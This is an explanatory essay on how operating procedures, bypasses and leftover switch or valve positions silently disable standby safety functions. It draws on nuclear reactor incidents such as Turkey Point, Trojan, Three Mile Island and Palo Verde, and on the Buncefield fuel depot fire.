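# Safety functions disabled by operating procedures that tests do not cover

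## Safety functions, configuration states and latent failures

Power stations, chemical works and aircraft have safety equipment that is idle in normal operation but must work immediately in an emergency. Engineers work hard to keep its parts from breaking, but the equipment can also fail with every part in working order because someone has left a valve shut, a circuit breaker open or an automatic start switched off. Many of the documented cases come from nuclear power, where operators must report such lapses to a regulator.

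One latent failure came to light on 13 November 1996, when the crew of Oskarshamn-2, a Swedish reactor, ran a functional test of the emergency core cooling system, which pumps water into the reactor if the normal coolant leaks away. Neither of its two pumps started, because nobody had closed their power supply breakers again after the annual testing. *Undetected Latent Failures of Safety-Related Systems* (Lydell 1998), a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, puts the outage at 413 hours, about 17 days, and attributes it to a deficient procedure. In September 1988, the breakers of two emergency cooling pumps at the neighbouring reactor, Oskarshamn-1, had also stayed open after maintenance, but for less than three hours.

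No pipe broke during those 17 days. If one had, Lydell thinks, the emergency instructions would probably have prompted the operators to try to restore the lost function. That may well be right, but the function would then have depended on the operators making a diagnosis under pressure instead of on an automatic start.

### Why a shut-down reactor still needs cooling

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, falling to around 15 a day later. Operators cannot turn this heat off, and if water stops carrying it away, the water around the fuel boils off and the fuel eventually melts.

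In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, hot water from the core flows through steam generators, large heat exchangers where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. Main feedwater pumps keep the steam generators supplied with water. When those pumps stop, the *auxiliary feedwater* system, a reserve set of pumps, sends in enough water to remove the decay heat. If the reactor itself loses water, *emergency core cooling* injects more straight into it. Boiling water reactors such as Oskarshamn-2 make their steam inside the reactor vessel, so they have no steam generators, but they also need emergency core cooling.

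Both systems are idle nearly all the time, so it is hard to know what condition they are in. If someone shuts a main feedwater valve by mistake, the plant trips within minutes and the error is obvious, but a shut valve in the auxiliary feedwater line has no effect until the plant needs the water.

### Terms

A *safety function* is something a system must do to prevent or limit harm, such as getting water to the core after a leak. A *demand* is an event that requires the safety function to act. *Standby equipment* runs only in response to a demand or during a test.

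Designers usually install several redundant sets of standby equipment, called *trains*. Forsmark-1, another Swedish reactor, lost power in two of its four trains during an electrical disturbance in 2006. No pipe had broken, and emergency cooling from the other two trains was more than enough to keep the water level above the core, according to the event report held by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy.

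Redundancy of this sort works very well against unrelated faults. If two trains each fail one time in a hundred, independently, both fail together one time in ten thousand. Redundancy does very little against a *common-cause failure*, in which several redundant components fail from one cause. At Oskarshamn-2 that cause was the way the annual testing ended, and a third pump under the same procedure would presumably have failed too.

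A *bypass*, or block, is the deliberate and usually temporary disabling of a safety function or one of its channels. Crews often have good reasons to use one. At Ringhals-2 in August 1997, someone had opened the relays for the automatic start of safety injection (the pumping of emergency water into the reactor) to keep an unwanted start from overpressurising the cooling circuit. Lydell reports that the relays were found still open during the next startup. The function had been out of service for 17 hours.

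A plant's *configuration state* is the combination of its switch positions, valve positions, bypasses, settings and operating mode at a given time. An *operating procedure* is the set of written or customary steps by which people, or software acting for them, run, maintain and test the system. These steps move the plant from one configuration state to another. The definition of configuration state includes operating mode because the same valve position can be right in one mode and wrong in another. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Topical Report* (2025), a study of pooled event data from several countries, describes one such case. As a plant was being brought to shutdown, its crew locked the valves of the accumulators, which are tanks of borated water for emergency injection, in the closed position. The valves were going to be closed eventually, but the crew closed them while the plant still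 needed the tanks.

Finally, a *latent failure* is a condition that would defeat a safety function on demand but shows no sign before then, such as the open breakers at Oskarshamn-2. The loss of cooling at Barsebäck-2 in May 1999 was serious but hardly latent. Someone mistakenly closed eight valves during a routine inspection, which cut off the cooling on which the containment spray, the residual heat removal system and the diesel generators all depended. That is a far larger loss than two pumps, but the operators noticed, shut the reactor down by hand and restored the cooling after six minutes in all, according to the Laka Foundation's *Temporary Loss of the seawater cooling systems*.

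### Two conditions for working on demand

All of this fits a simple model. Let *H* mean that the parts are healthy, let *c* be the configuration state at the moment of the demand, and let *S* be the set of configuration states in which the safety function can act. Then:

the function works on demand only if *H* is true **and** *c* is in *S*.

If those are the only two ways to fail, the chance of failure on demand splits into two terms:

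P(failure) = P(not *H*) + P(*H*, but *c* outside *S*).

A better pump reduces the first term but not the second. The model also applies to other systems. For example, a bug-free program that checks an AI agent's actions can still be unable to stop those actions under a particular deployment's settings.

*S* is a set of combinations, so checking each switch or task separately does not show whether the whole state is in *S*. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes a plant where staff made both residual heat removal pumps unavailable by running two independent tests at the same time, although either test alone would have left a pump in reserve.

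*S* also depends on the demand, since a state that is good enough for a small leak may not be good enough for a large one. The Laka Foundation's *Both low head safety injection motors declared inoperable* describes a plant where staff found in December 2005 that the motors of both low-pressure emergency injection pumps were getting too little cooling water. The motors had been unavailable for certain accident scenarios for an extended period, and the plant's surveillance, maintenance and testing had not detected the problem.

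On this model, a successful test proves that the parts were healthy and that the state *in which the test ran* was in *S*, for a demand like the one the test imitated. It does not prove that the state is still in *S* an hour later, after the crew has put everything back or believes it has. At Oskarshamn-2, the annual testing left the plant outside *S*. The November test revealed the problem because it ran with the breakers as they stood. If the crew had first closed every breaker the test needed, both pumps would probably have started, and the 17 days would have gone unnoticed.

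### Latent errors

The idea that a mistake can remain in a plant for months before it matters goes back at least to the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who wrote about it with O. M. Pedersen in 1984. The psychologist James Reason made it widely known in *Human Error* (1990). He separated active errors, whose effects appear almost at once, from latent errors, whose effects stay dormant until they combine with something else and breach the system's defences. Active errors are typically made by pilots or control-room operators, while latent errors come more often from people removed from the accident in time and place, such as designers, managers and maintenance staff.

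Reason's term refers to the mistake, whereas "latent failure", as defined above, refers to the condition that the mistake leaves behind in the equipment. The distinction matters because one latent error can produce another. Lydell sorts latent errors in nuclear plants into six categories:

- errors of design, construction or installation
- mispositioned equipment
- gaps in the inspection programme for pipes and vessels
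- errors in procedures
- programming errors
- safety conditions that nobody analysed when the plant got its licence

Mispositioned equipment, the subject of Lydell's survey, often results from one of the others. For example, a valve may be in the wrong position because a procedure omits a step, and the procedure may omit the step because nobody analysed that state of the plant.

Reliability analysts call many of these failures *pre-initiator human failure events*. The initiator is whatever starts an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of power. A human failure event is the loss of a component, system or function through human inaction or inappropriate action, and it is "pre-initiator" if it happens before the accident begins. Misaligned valves and miscalibrated instruments are the standard examples. The Nuclear Energy Agency grades these events by latency, the time between the act and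 the failure or its discovery. Low latency means minutes or hours, medium means days or months, and high means more than several months. Analysts treat an unknown latency as high, which is sensible because an error that nobody can date may have been there for a very long time.

"Human failure event" is a slightly unfortunate name, though, because it covers technicians who correctly followed a faulty procedure as well as those who skipped a step.

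### Broken parts, departures and faulty procedures

When standby equipment does not respond, there are three quite different explanations, and they call for different remedies.

A part may have failed, as in January 1993, when a diesel generator at South Texas-1 would not start in its monthly test. Lydell reports that painters had let paint run into the ports of the fuel injection pumps, and that the generator had been out of action for about 600 hours. Although people caused the failure, they did so by damaging a part, so *H* was false. Surveillance tests, the periodic tests of standby equipment, are meant to find faults of this kind, and this one did.

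A person may also have departed from the procedure. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists a plant where the crew left the flow control valves of the auxiliary feedwater system closed after a reactor trip. The crew did not follow the plant's written guidance for confirming the position of those valves.

The remaining possibility is that people followed a procedure that was itself wrong or incomplete. At a plant that Lydell does not name, safety injection started needlessly in December 1982 and the reactor shut down. The crew then blocked both trains of emergency core cooling, as the emergency procedure required. The block stayed on when the plant entered hot standby, in which the reactor is shut down but still hot and under pressure, and both trains were unavailable for 22.5 hours. Lydell attributes this to the emergency procedure. In a case from the Nuclear Energy Agency's collection, following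 the written lockout instructions for a shutdown disabled the valves that seal the containment, the building around the reactor.

To tell a departure from a faulty procedure, imagine a crew that carries out every written step exactly. The procedure is at fault if that crew would leave the plant outside *S*, even if the real crew was also careless. Otherwise, the procedure was adequate and the real crew departed from it. This may not settle cases where staff misread a procedure. In 1984, both trains of a safety ventilation system at the Cook-1 plant were out of service for about 12 hours because staff misinterpreted a test procedure. Whether to blame the reader or the text depends on how easy the text was to misread.

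Procedural and human causes are often mixed. The Nuclear Energy Agency's analysts studied 51 events in which every redundant component failed, and they judged procedures to be the sole or main root cause in 39, with human action contributing in 14 of those. They had selected the events for human or procedural causes, so these proportions do not apply to equipment failures in general. They also warn that the root cause identified depends partly on the method of investigation. Investigators may stop at "the procedure was inadequate" when a broader inquiry would have found that the organisation had failed to support its workers.

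Even so, faulty procedures are the core of the subject, because the usual defences against human error do little about them. A forgetful technician makes the mistake only sometimes, and a colleague with a checklist can catch it. But a faulty procedure produces the same wrong state every time, in every train, and can do so in every reactor that shares the document. Six of the 51 events affected more than one reactor, and procedures played a part in all six. A colleague who checks the valves against the same faulty checklist will approve the wrong positions as correct. Lydell notes that American plants tended to respond to mispositioned equipment with discipline and counselling, and seldom with status alarms or position markers. That response may reduce carelessness, but a crew that follows instructions more closely will also carry out a faulty procedure more reliably.

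A faulty procedure is also hard to find in advance. Analysts who estimate human error before an accident normally look through the procedures for places where people might slip. The Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that it is difficult to identify inadequate procedures this way.

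## Switches, valves and bypasses that disable a safety function

In July 1997, operators at Turkey Point Unit 3, a pressurised water reactor in Florida, started a pump without using its control room switch. For the next three and a half months, one of the auxiliary feedwater system's automatic starts worked only while a different pump was running. The consequences would probably have been minor even if the pump had failed.

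### Turkey Point, 1997

Unit 3 has two main feedwater pumps, 3A and 3B. If both stop, three auxiliary pumps shared with Unit 4 start automatically. But operators also stop the main pumps on purpose, and they don't want the auxiliary pumps to start every time. The designers therefore wired each main pump's control-room switch into the auxiliary pumps' start circuit.

The switch has Stop and Start positions, and a spring returns it to the middle when the operator lets go. A small coloured flag shows which way the operator last turned it, red for Start and green for Stop. Each pump motor also has a circuit breaker. An open breaker means the pump is off, which is easy to confuse with valves, where open means water can flow.

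The plant's owner, Florida Power & Light, later had to report the event to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In that report, Mihalakea and Hovey (1997), in *Console Switch Position Disabled Auxiliary Feedwater Auto Start Logic*, set out the rule that the circuit follows:

auxiliary feedwater starts if (3A breaker open) **and** (3B breaker open) **and** (3A flag red **or** 3B flag red).

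| 3A breaker | 3B breaker | 3A flag | 3B flag | Auxiliary feedwater starts? | How the plant gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | either | either | either | No | 3A is running |
| open | closed | either | either | No | 3B is running |
| open | open | red | red | Yes | Both pumps tripped |
| open | open | red | green | Yes | 3A tripped, and 3B either was off already or tripped after a local start |
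| open | open | green | red | Yes | 3A was off, and 3B either tripped or failed to start from the control room |
| open | open | green | green | **No** | Operators stopped both pumps, **or** 3A was off and 3B tripped after a local start |

A failed start of 3B had unintentionally started auxiliary feedwater before. On 4 January 1987, with the reactor shut down but hot and 3A off, an operator turned the 3B switch to Start, held it for several seconds and let go. The pump did not start, but auxiliary feedwater did, because both breakers were open and the flag was now red. According to Florida Power & Light's *Automatic Auxiliary Feedwater Pump Actuation Following Attempt to Start Steam Generator Feedwater Pump* (1987), electricians checked the switch, the breaker and the wiring and found nothing wrong, and the next attempt worked. On 11 April 1997 the 3B breaker failed to close during another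 start, and auxiliary feedwater again started unintentionally.

After the April event, the plant's engineers recommended starting the first main pump from a push-button near the pump. A local start doesn't move the control-room switch, so the flag stays green and a stuck breaker can't trigger auxiliary feedwater. Once the pump was running, an operator was to turn the control-room switch briefly to Start to arm the circuit and turn the flag red.

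The plant began to change its procedure on 22 July and approved the new text on 25 August. On 30 July, a steam valve closed by accident and the reactor tripped. That afternoon the crew started 3B from the local button. Mihalakea and Hovey report that the crew considered this the conservative choice because it ruled out an unwanted start of auxiliary feedwater. It did, but the green flag also prevents a start that is needed, and nobody turned the switch afterwards. The operators knew that engineering had looked at local starts as a way around the problem, but the procedure they were using gave no instructions for one.

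#### When the start was disabled

The reactor began startup at 04:13 the next morning with 3B running and 3A off. If 3B had tripped then, both breakers would have been open and both flags green, as if the operators had stopped both pumps on purpose, and auxiliary feedwater would not have started on that signal.

The other pump, 3A, was running from 18:45 that evening, and its red flag was enough to start auxiliary feedwater if both pumps tripped. The start was disabled again when 3A stopped for nearly a day on 14 August. In total, it was disabled for about 38 of the roughly 2,560 hours between the startup and the discovery, and it worked the rest of the time only because of the 3A flag.

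In the model above, a green flag on 3B was inside *S* or outside it depending on the state of 3A. The plant's technical specifications, the operating rules attached to its licence, were stricter than the circuit. They required a red flag for every running main pump, so the plant breached them for the whole 106 days.

Florida Power & Light had described the circuit differently in 1987, saying that auxiliary feedwater starts if neither main pump is running and at least one of them stopped by some means other than its control switch. The designers presumably intended this, and the description matches the wiring as long as operators start every pump from the control room, as they nearly always had except during tests. But it is wrong for a pump started locally, which can trip on a fault without starting auxiliary feedwater. It is also wrong for a pump that never ran, as the event in the same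 report shows. Anyone who judged the local start by this description would have seen no harm in it.

#### Why nobody noticed

A green flag on the control panel was evidence of the problem, since a running pump should not have one. But an information tag about defects in the pump's casing hid the flag from operators walking along the panel. They did not think the tag was badly placed, because they did not regard the flag as an indicator for the pump.

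Seeing the flag might not have helped the operators much, because they did not know it was related to auxiliary feedwater and had instructions not to turn switches just to make flags match unless a procedure required it. The startup procedure included a check of switch positions before each change of mode, but the feedwater pump switches were not on its list, so a crew that did the check correctly would still have judged the plant ready.

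At about 18:00 on 14 November, with the reactor at full power, an operator doing the once-per-shift review of instruments and equipment asked why 3B had a green flag when it was running. The only repair needed was to turn the switch to Start and let it spring back, which someone did twenty minutes later.

#### What would still have worked

Auxiliary feedwater at Turkey Point has several other start signals:

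- very low water level in any steam generator
- any safety injection signal
- loss of off-site power, or of either of two main electrical supply buses on either unit
- a separate backup circuit for accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down
- an operator starting it by hand

The signal from the main pumps only starts the auxiliary pumps earlier. If it fails, water in the steam generators keeps boiling off until it reaches the low-level setting, and the auxiliary pumps start then. The plant's accident analysis relies on the low-level and safety injection signals, not on the pump trip. For a loss of normal feedwater, it assumes that auxiliary feedwater begins 120 seconds after the low-level signal. Mihalakea and Hovey conclude that the event had no safety significance.

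That seems close to right for this event alone, but it depends on the low-level signal being available, and the same reactor lost that signal in 2003.

### Blocks that outlast their purpose

Unlike the people at Turkey Point, someone who uses a bypass intends to disable a safety function, usually for a good reason. The danger is that the bypass stays in place after that reason no longer applies.

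Westinghouse built the reactors in the next two cases, and its design lets operators block automatic safety injection after it has started. They need the block because the signal that started the injection may still be present, which would prevent them from taking control of the pumps to switch to recirculating the water already injected or to return the plant to normal after a false alarm. While the block is on, injection will start only if someone starts it by hand.

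The operating mode determines whether the block is acceptable. American rules define six modes for a pressurised water reactor: power operation (Mode 1), startup (2), hot standby (3), hot shutdown (4), cold shutdown (5) and refuelling (6). Automatic safety injection must be available in Modes 1 to 4.

Lydell lists a December 1982 event, without naming the plant, in which both trains were blocked for 22.5 hours. It took place at North Anna-1, and Chiramal (1983) reviewed it for the NRC in *Blocking of Automatic Safety Injection (SI) Signals*. The emergency procedure that called for the block implied that the crew had 30 hours to remove it, but Chiramal read the technical specifications as allowing only one hour.

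The figure of 30 hours may have come from the technical specifications, which contain a 30-hour limit, but that limit is for cooling the plant from hot standby to cold shutdown. The specifications were not easy to apply here because the relevant table gave instructions for one missing channel but not for two. The crew would have had to use a general rule elsewhere in the document.

Chiramal does not record how the crew discovered the block. They removed it by closing the reactor trip breakers, which open to drop the control rods. Operators must close these breakers before withdrawing the rods, so an ordinary startup would eventually have cleared the block. But the block could remain for a long time if the reactor stayed in hot standby. Chiramal thought the same thing could happen at any Westinghouse pressurised water reactor, because operators always use the block after a safety injection.

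#### Trojan, August 1982

In the other case, at the Trojan plant in Oregon, both trains were also blocked while the reactor was hot, but this came about quite differently.

Trojan was preparing to restart after a refuelling outage that had begun in March. The crew unblocked both trains, as the startup instructions required. While the plant was still in cold shutdown, they blocked both again to prevent a false start of safety injection while they prepared to heat it up. This was reasonable in a cold plant, but they then heated the reactor through Mode 4 and into Mode 3, to about 290 °C and more than 150 times atmospheric pressure, with both trains still blocked.

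According to Portland General Electric (1982), the plant's owner, the operators on shift knew about the block and had discussed what they would do if the reactor needed safety injection. They did not know that the rules required the automatic start in Modes 3 and 4. The operations supervisor found the problem on 20 August, during a routine walk through the control room. Portland General Electric gives the duration as 43 hours and 39 minutes, although the clock times in its report add up to an hour less.

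Lydell's survey lists an event with the same date and nearly the same duration and attributes it to a procedural deficiency, but Portland General Electric blames its operators. The evidence here supports the company, because the crew missed a written step. A plant order required a special work sheet whenever anyone took safety equipment out of service. The sheet would have told the crew which modes needed the equipment, but nobody filled one in. At North Anna, by contrast, a crew that followed the emergency procedure exactly would still have gone wrong.

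The company also argued that the event had no effect on safety, because the crew could have started injection by hand and the fuel was producing little heat after nearly five months of shutdown. Both points have some merit, and a crew that knows about a block and has a plan is much better off than one that doesn't know. But the shutdown was long only by luck, and the same block after a short outage would have left much more heat to remove.

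Lydell's tables list Trojan again for 1990, when the plant reported finding the control switches for high-pressure injection in the "pull-to-lock" position, which stops a pump from starting automatically.

#### Bypasses against false starts

The block at Trojan, the local start at Turkey Point and the open relays at Ringhals-2 in 1997 were all meant to stop safety equipment from starting when it wasn't needed. Lydell lists another example from November 1983, at a plant where two units shared some safety equipment. An electrical jumper fitted to prevent false starts of the shared equipment also kept the standby gas treatment system, which filters air before it leaves the building, from starting automatically. The jumper stayed in place for about 1,440 hours, or two months.

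False starts wear pumps and push cold water into hot pipes, and the plant may have to report each one to the regulator. They are also usually easier to notice than a disabled safety function. An operator who disables a safety function to prevent a false start gets the benefit the same day, while the harm appears only if the function is needed. This helps explain why crews find such measures attractive and call them conservative.

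### Breakers and valves left over from other work

Tests and repairs also require equipment to be switched off or shut off, and someone has to restore it afterwards. At Oskarshamn-2 in 1996, pump breakers were left open after such work. A standby pump stands still whether or not its breaker is ready to supply power, so the operators could not have noticed the problem by looking at the pumps. The event was rated 2 on the seven-step international scale for nuclear events.

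Ringhals-4, another Swedish reactor, had an event with the same rating in September 1997. Before an air test of the containment, staff closed two motor-operated valves in the containment spray system, which cools and depressurises the building after a large leak. They did not reopen the valves after the test. Lydell reports that the condition lasted 20 hours and was discovered during startup.

Safety equipment can also be left in the wrong state after it has worked correctly. At Catawba-2 in October 1994, a reactor trip started auxiliary feedwater, which ran properly for eight hours. The crew then returned to main feedwater and set the auxiliary flow controllers to zero. The valves stayed closed for 60 hours and through three shift changes. Lydell blames both the emergency procedure and the shift handover procedure. Each new crew presumably left the settings as it found them.

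Position indicators are not always reliable either. In October 1982, staff at an unnamed plant found that the isolation valves of both containment spray trains had been locked shut since before the reactor first ran, about a year earlier. The valve stems did not match the design drawings, so the position indications were false.

#### Turkey Point again, 2003

In all of these cases somebody could have said, at the time, which equipment was out of service. That was not so at Turkey Point Unit 3 on 1 March 2003. FPL's *Disabling Both Auxiliary Feedwater Trains Inadvertently During Mode 3* (2003) describes how staff there carried out a planned isolation correctly and disabled a safety function that was not on their list. (FPL is Florida Power & Light.)

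The reactor was in hot standby on its way to a refuelling outage. To make the rod control system safe to work on, operators followed a *clearance*, a list of breakers to open and valves to shut before a job. They opened one breaker at 00:59 and another at 01:13, cutting power to the relay racks of the reactor protection system, the system that shuts the reactor down. They intended to cut the power, and doing so was harmless because the reactor was already shut down.

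The relay that shuts down the reactor when the water in a steam generator falls too low also starts auxiliary feedwater. With the racks dead, neither train could start auxiliary feedwater on low level.

People from several departments had worked on the clearance, but nobody had noticed the connection. The list of what each breaker supplied and the operating diagrams both mentioned reactor protection but left out auxiliary feedwater. Planners had included the two breakers to give the workers extra protection and to avoid having to revise the clearance later, both sensible reasons. FPL names the omission of auxiliary feedwater from the list as the root cause and the shared relay as a contributing cause.

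The operators discovered the disabled function through something very close to a real demand. They were cooling the steam generators by draining and refilling them, which took the water below the 10 per cent level at which auxiliary feedwater starts. They expected the steam valves of the auxiliary pumps to open. The reactor operator saw that the valves had not moved and asked for an investigation, which found the cause at about 23:00. The plant had needed the function for 5 hours and 52 minutes after the second breaker opened, but by the time the cause was found it was in cold shutdown and no longer needed it.

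If the crew had cooled down another way, the water might never have reached 10 per cent, and the clearance would have gone back into the database for the next outage. Something similar probably happened in March 2002, when the plant used the equivalent clearance on Unit 4. That reactor was in a mode that did not require auxiliary feedwater, so the two steps were harmless. The clearance did not restrict the modes in which it could be used, and the same steps later disabled both trains.

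FPL judged that this event, too, was not significant for safety. Main feedwater pump 3A was removing the heat, two further standby pumps were available, and a trip of 3A would have started auxiliary feedwater. The company could dismiss the loss of the low-level signal in 2003 largely because this pump-trip signal would have covered for it. In 1997 the pump-trip signal was the one disabled, and the company had relied on the low-level signal in the same way.

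Each argument is reasonable by itself, but neither holds if both states occur together. In hot standby, with 3A the only main pump running, the pump-trip signal works only if someone has armed a switch from the control room. The crew skipped this step in 1997 when they started a pump in the same mode on the same reactor. There is no sign that they skipped it in 2003, and the plant had corrected the procedure by then. Still, two reports that each find no significance do not show that the combination is safe.

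FPL acknowledges another limit to its argument. A fault in the feedwater controls can leave the steam generators short of water while the pump keeps running. In that case there is no pump trip to start auxiliary feedwater, and the operators would have had to start it by hand, as their procedures instructed.

### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

Unlike in the earlier cases, an accident coincided with a disabled safety function at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the main feedwater pumps stopped and the auxiliary pumps started as designed, but none of their water reached the steam generators because valves in both trains were shut.

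Investigators never established for certain how the valves came to be shut. The most likely explanation is that the crew closed them for a test about two days earlier and did not reopen them afterwards, as the test required. The control panel had lights for the valve positions, but operators testified that a maintenance tag hid one of them. A tag also hid the flag at Turkey Point 18 years later. Crews did not systematically check valve positions at shift changes. They were also used to seeing many alarms lit, and one supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52. About eight minutes into the accident, an operator noticed that the valves were shut and opened them.

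The NRC took the closed valves very seriously at first. Its bulletins from those weeks, collected in its *Report of the Bulletins and Orders Task Force* (1980), list them first among six failures that led to the core damage and the release of radioactivity. In a bulletin of 11 April, the NRC told the owners of other pressurised water reactors to study the "extreme seriousness and consequences" of blocking both trains at once.

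The valves probably did not destroy the core, however. The same list includes a relief valve that stuck open and let coolant escape, and a misleading level reading that led operators to cut back emergency injection too early. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that eight minutes without auxiliary feedwater made no significant difference to the outcome, except that it added to the operators' confusion.

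It is therefore wrong to cite Three Mile Island as a meltdown caused by two closed valves, but the accident does show that a plant can operate with both trains of a safety system shut off, and that the system can be needed during that time. It also gives some support to Lydell's view that operators would often restore a lost function during a real emergency, since the operators restored this one in eight minutes. Until then, however, they had one more fault to find in an accident they already did not understand.

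### The Buncefield high-level switch

At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, the safety function was to stop filling a tank before it overflowed. Its failure led to the largest fire in peacetime Britain. The official account is *Buncefield* (2011) by the Competent Authority, the joint body of two agencies that regulates major hazard sites in England and Wales.

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. Its gauge showed the level on a control room screen and set off three alarms as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch, set above the highest of these alarm levels, was meant to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

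The switch worked by a chain of simple movements. As the tank filled, its floating lid rose until it touched a hanging weight and lifted it. The weight raised a magnet, the magnet operated an electrical contact, and the contact triggered the shutdown. Since nobody wants to test such a device by overfilling a tank, the maker, TAV Engineering, had added a lever on the outside:

- With the lever horizontal, the switch was in its working position.
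- Raising the lever lifted the magnet by hand and set off the alarm circuit, just as the lid would have done.
- Lowering it disabled the switch.

The lever had a lowered position because the same model could also detect low levels, and technicians tested that function by pushing the lever down. The lowered position had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal between tests. Without the padlock, someone could leave the lever down, or it could drop by itself.

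The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch in July 2004 and did not fit the padlock. Its staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. TAV had not told them otherwise, though the Competent Authority holds that Motherwell should have found out. After each periodic test, the lever was left either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. A technician could therefore raise the lever, hear the right alarm, record a pass and leave the switch unable to work.

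On the evening of 10 December 2005, the depot began filling Tank 912 with petrol. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, as it had occasionally done since a service in August. The level on the screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. All three gauge alarms were set above the stuck reading, so none sounded. The supervisors habitually relied on these alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full.

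The control room also had little chance of learning from the switch that it was disabled, because even a working high-level switch gives no signal until the fuel reaches it. At 05:37 petrol began to pour out of the vents in the tank's roof. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across, and members of the public and tanker drivers noticed it before the control room did. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people but killed nobody, mainly because it was early on a Sunday morning and the industrial estate next door was nearly empty.

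Both terms of the earlier model for failure on demand appear in this accident. The gauge was a broken part that kept sticking. Nothing was wrong with the switch except the position of its lever, although the Competent Authority criticises its design for including a dangerous position that this tank never needed. The depot could have survived the loss of either one alone. Staff knew about the gauge because they had seen it stick and contractors had come out to deal with it, but they had no such warning about the switch. Investigators recovered the switch from the wreckage, and in 2006 SHP, a British health and safety magazine, reported their finding that the position of the test lever would have been critical to whether it worked.

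## Operating conditions that change what safety equipment does

Most of the disabled functions described so far had a visible cause, such as an open breaker, a shut valve or a lowered lever. Safety equipment can also fail with every switch and valve in its proper place, because the way people run the system has changed the conditions in which the equipment must act. For example, a pump can start on time but draw in air, and a shutdown rod can move as designed but raise the reactor's power.

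### Palo Verde: air in the suction pipes

Palo Verde, in Arizona, has three pressurised water reactors. If one loses coolant through a broken pipe, its emergency pumps first take water from a refuelling water tank. The water escaping from the break collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment. When the tank is down to about 10 per cent, an automatic signal stops the low-pressure pumps and switches the high-pressure injection pumps and the containment spray pumps to the sump, so that they recirculate the water collected there.

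The pipe from the sump has a valve inside the containment, another outside it, and then a check valve, which lets water flow only towards the pumps. In July 2004, the plant's engineers realised that the pipe was empty from the first valve to the check valve at all three reactors. The NRC (2005) put the volume of air at about 115 cubic feet (3.3 cubic metres), roughly 30 per cent of the piping between the sump and the pumps. The rest of the system, including the pipe from the tank, held water, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Empty Pipe Dreams at Palo Verde*.

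Two routine tests kept the pipe empty. Every three months, staff opened and closed the valves to check that they moved, and any water in the pipe ran into the sump while the inner valve was open. The procedure did not tell staff to refill the pipe. Every 18 months, a leak test filled the pipe with water. Until 1992, the crew left the water there afterwards, so the pipe stayed full until the next valve test, for at most about three months in every 18. Staff then had to remove the water from the sump during refuelling outages. In June 1992, the plant added an instruction to drain the pipe at the end of the leak test so that staff would no longer have to do this.

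According to NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2005), a shift manager questioned the change at the time because an empty suction pipe might affect emergency cooling. The plant made the change anyway, without the required written safety evaluation. By 2004, operations staff generally believed that these pipes were supposed to be empty, although some engineers knew this was wrong.

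#### What the calculations assumed

The plant's safety report states that the safety injection piping will be full of water. A centrifugal pump needs enough pressure at its inlet to keep the water from boiling inside it. The report gives the available pressure as a height of water, 28.8 feet for the high-pressure injection pumps and 25.8 feet for the containment spray pumps, but both figures were calculated only for a full pipe. The system had vents and fill lines for the empty section, so a suitable procedure would have been enough to keep it full.

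According to a pump industry rule of thumb that the NRC inspectors consulted, up to about 2 per cent air by volume does no real harm to a pump at normal flow. Between 2 and 15 per cent, the effect depends on the design of the pump, and above 15 per cent most centrifugal pumps stop working properly. At very low flow, air can also collect in a pump and block it. Palo Verde's engineers considered whether the air might escape back into the containment, but they concluded that the water would move fast enough to push it towards the pumps.

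#### How much difference the air would have made

None of the three reactors had to recirculate water from the sump in an accident during those years, so nobody knows what would have happened. The owner, Arizona Public Service, paid for full-scale pump tests and concluded that the high-pressure pumps would have worked after any break more than 2 inches across. Smaller breaks were presumably worse because less water would flow through the pumps. The company estimated the added risk of core damage at 7 in a million per year.

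In its *Final Significance Determination for a Yellow Finding and Notice of Violation* (2005), the NRC agreed with many of the company's assumptions but doubted the tests. The tests used cooler water than an accident would produce, introduced the air differently from the way it sat in the pipe, and did not reproduce the changeover from tank to sump. The NRC estimated the added risk at 5.7 to 46 in a million per year. It rated the finding Yellow, meaning of substantial importance to safety, because 89 per cent of that range fell in the Yellow band, which starts at 10 in a million. This argument is rather crude because it treats every value in the range as equally likely, but even the company's figure was not far below the band.

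The duration is less open to dispute. The pipes had been empty since the reactors began operating in 1985, 1986 and 1987, except for limited periods after leak tests before 1992. The condition therefore lasted 17 to 19 years, compared with 17 days for the open breakers at Oskarshamn-2. It affected both trains at all three reactors.

The NRC also proposed a $50,000 penalty for the 1992 change. The company objected that the new instruction only returned the pipe to its condition before the leak test. The NRC rejected this objection, which was reasonable because the change put in writing something that contradicted the safety report. But the company was partly right, because the valve test had been emptying the pipes from the beginning and cancelling the 1992 change would not have solved the problem.

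#### How the air came to light

The NRC (2008) later pointed out that testing would not have found the air, because the tests do not draw water from the sump. NRC inspectors found a similar empty pipe at Waterford-3, in Louisiana, and Palo Verde learned of the air in its own pipe after Waterford's staff contacted it on 22 July 2004.

After learning that the pipes were empty, Palo Verde's design engineers spent two days looking for a document that justified it, but none existed. The NRC reports that an engineering section leader delayed telling the control room because he still believed the document existed, and because all three reactors would be affected if he was wrong. His belief was understandable, since the pipes had been empty for 18 years and this looked intentional. As a stopgap, the plant told operators to open the inner valve by hand early in an accident, so that sump water would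 fill most of the pipe before the pumps needed it. Staff had filled the pipes at all three reactors by 4 August.

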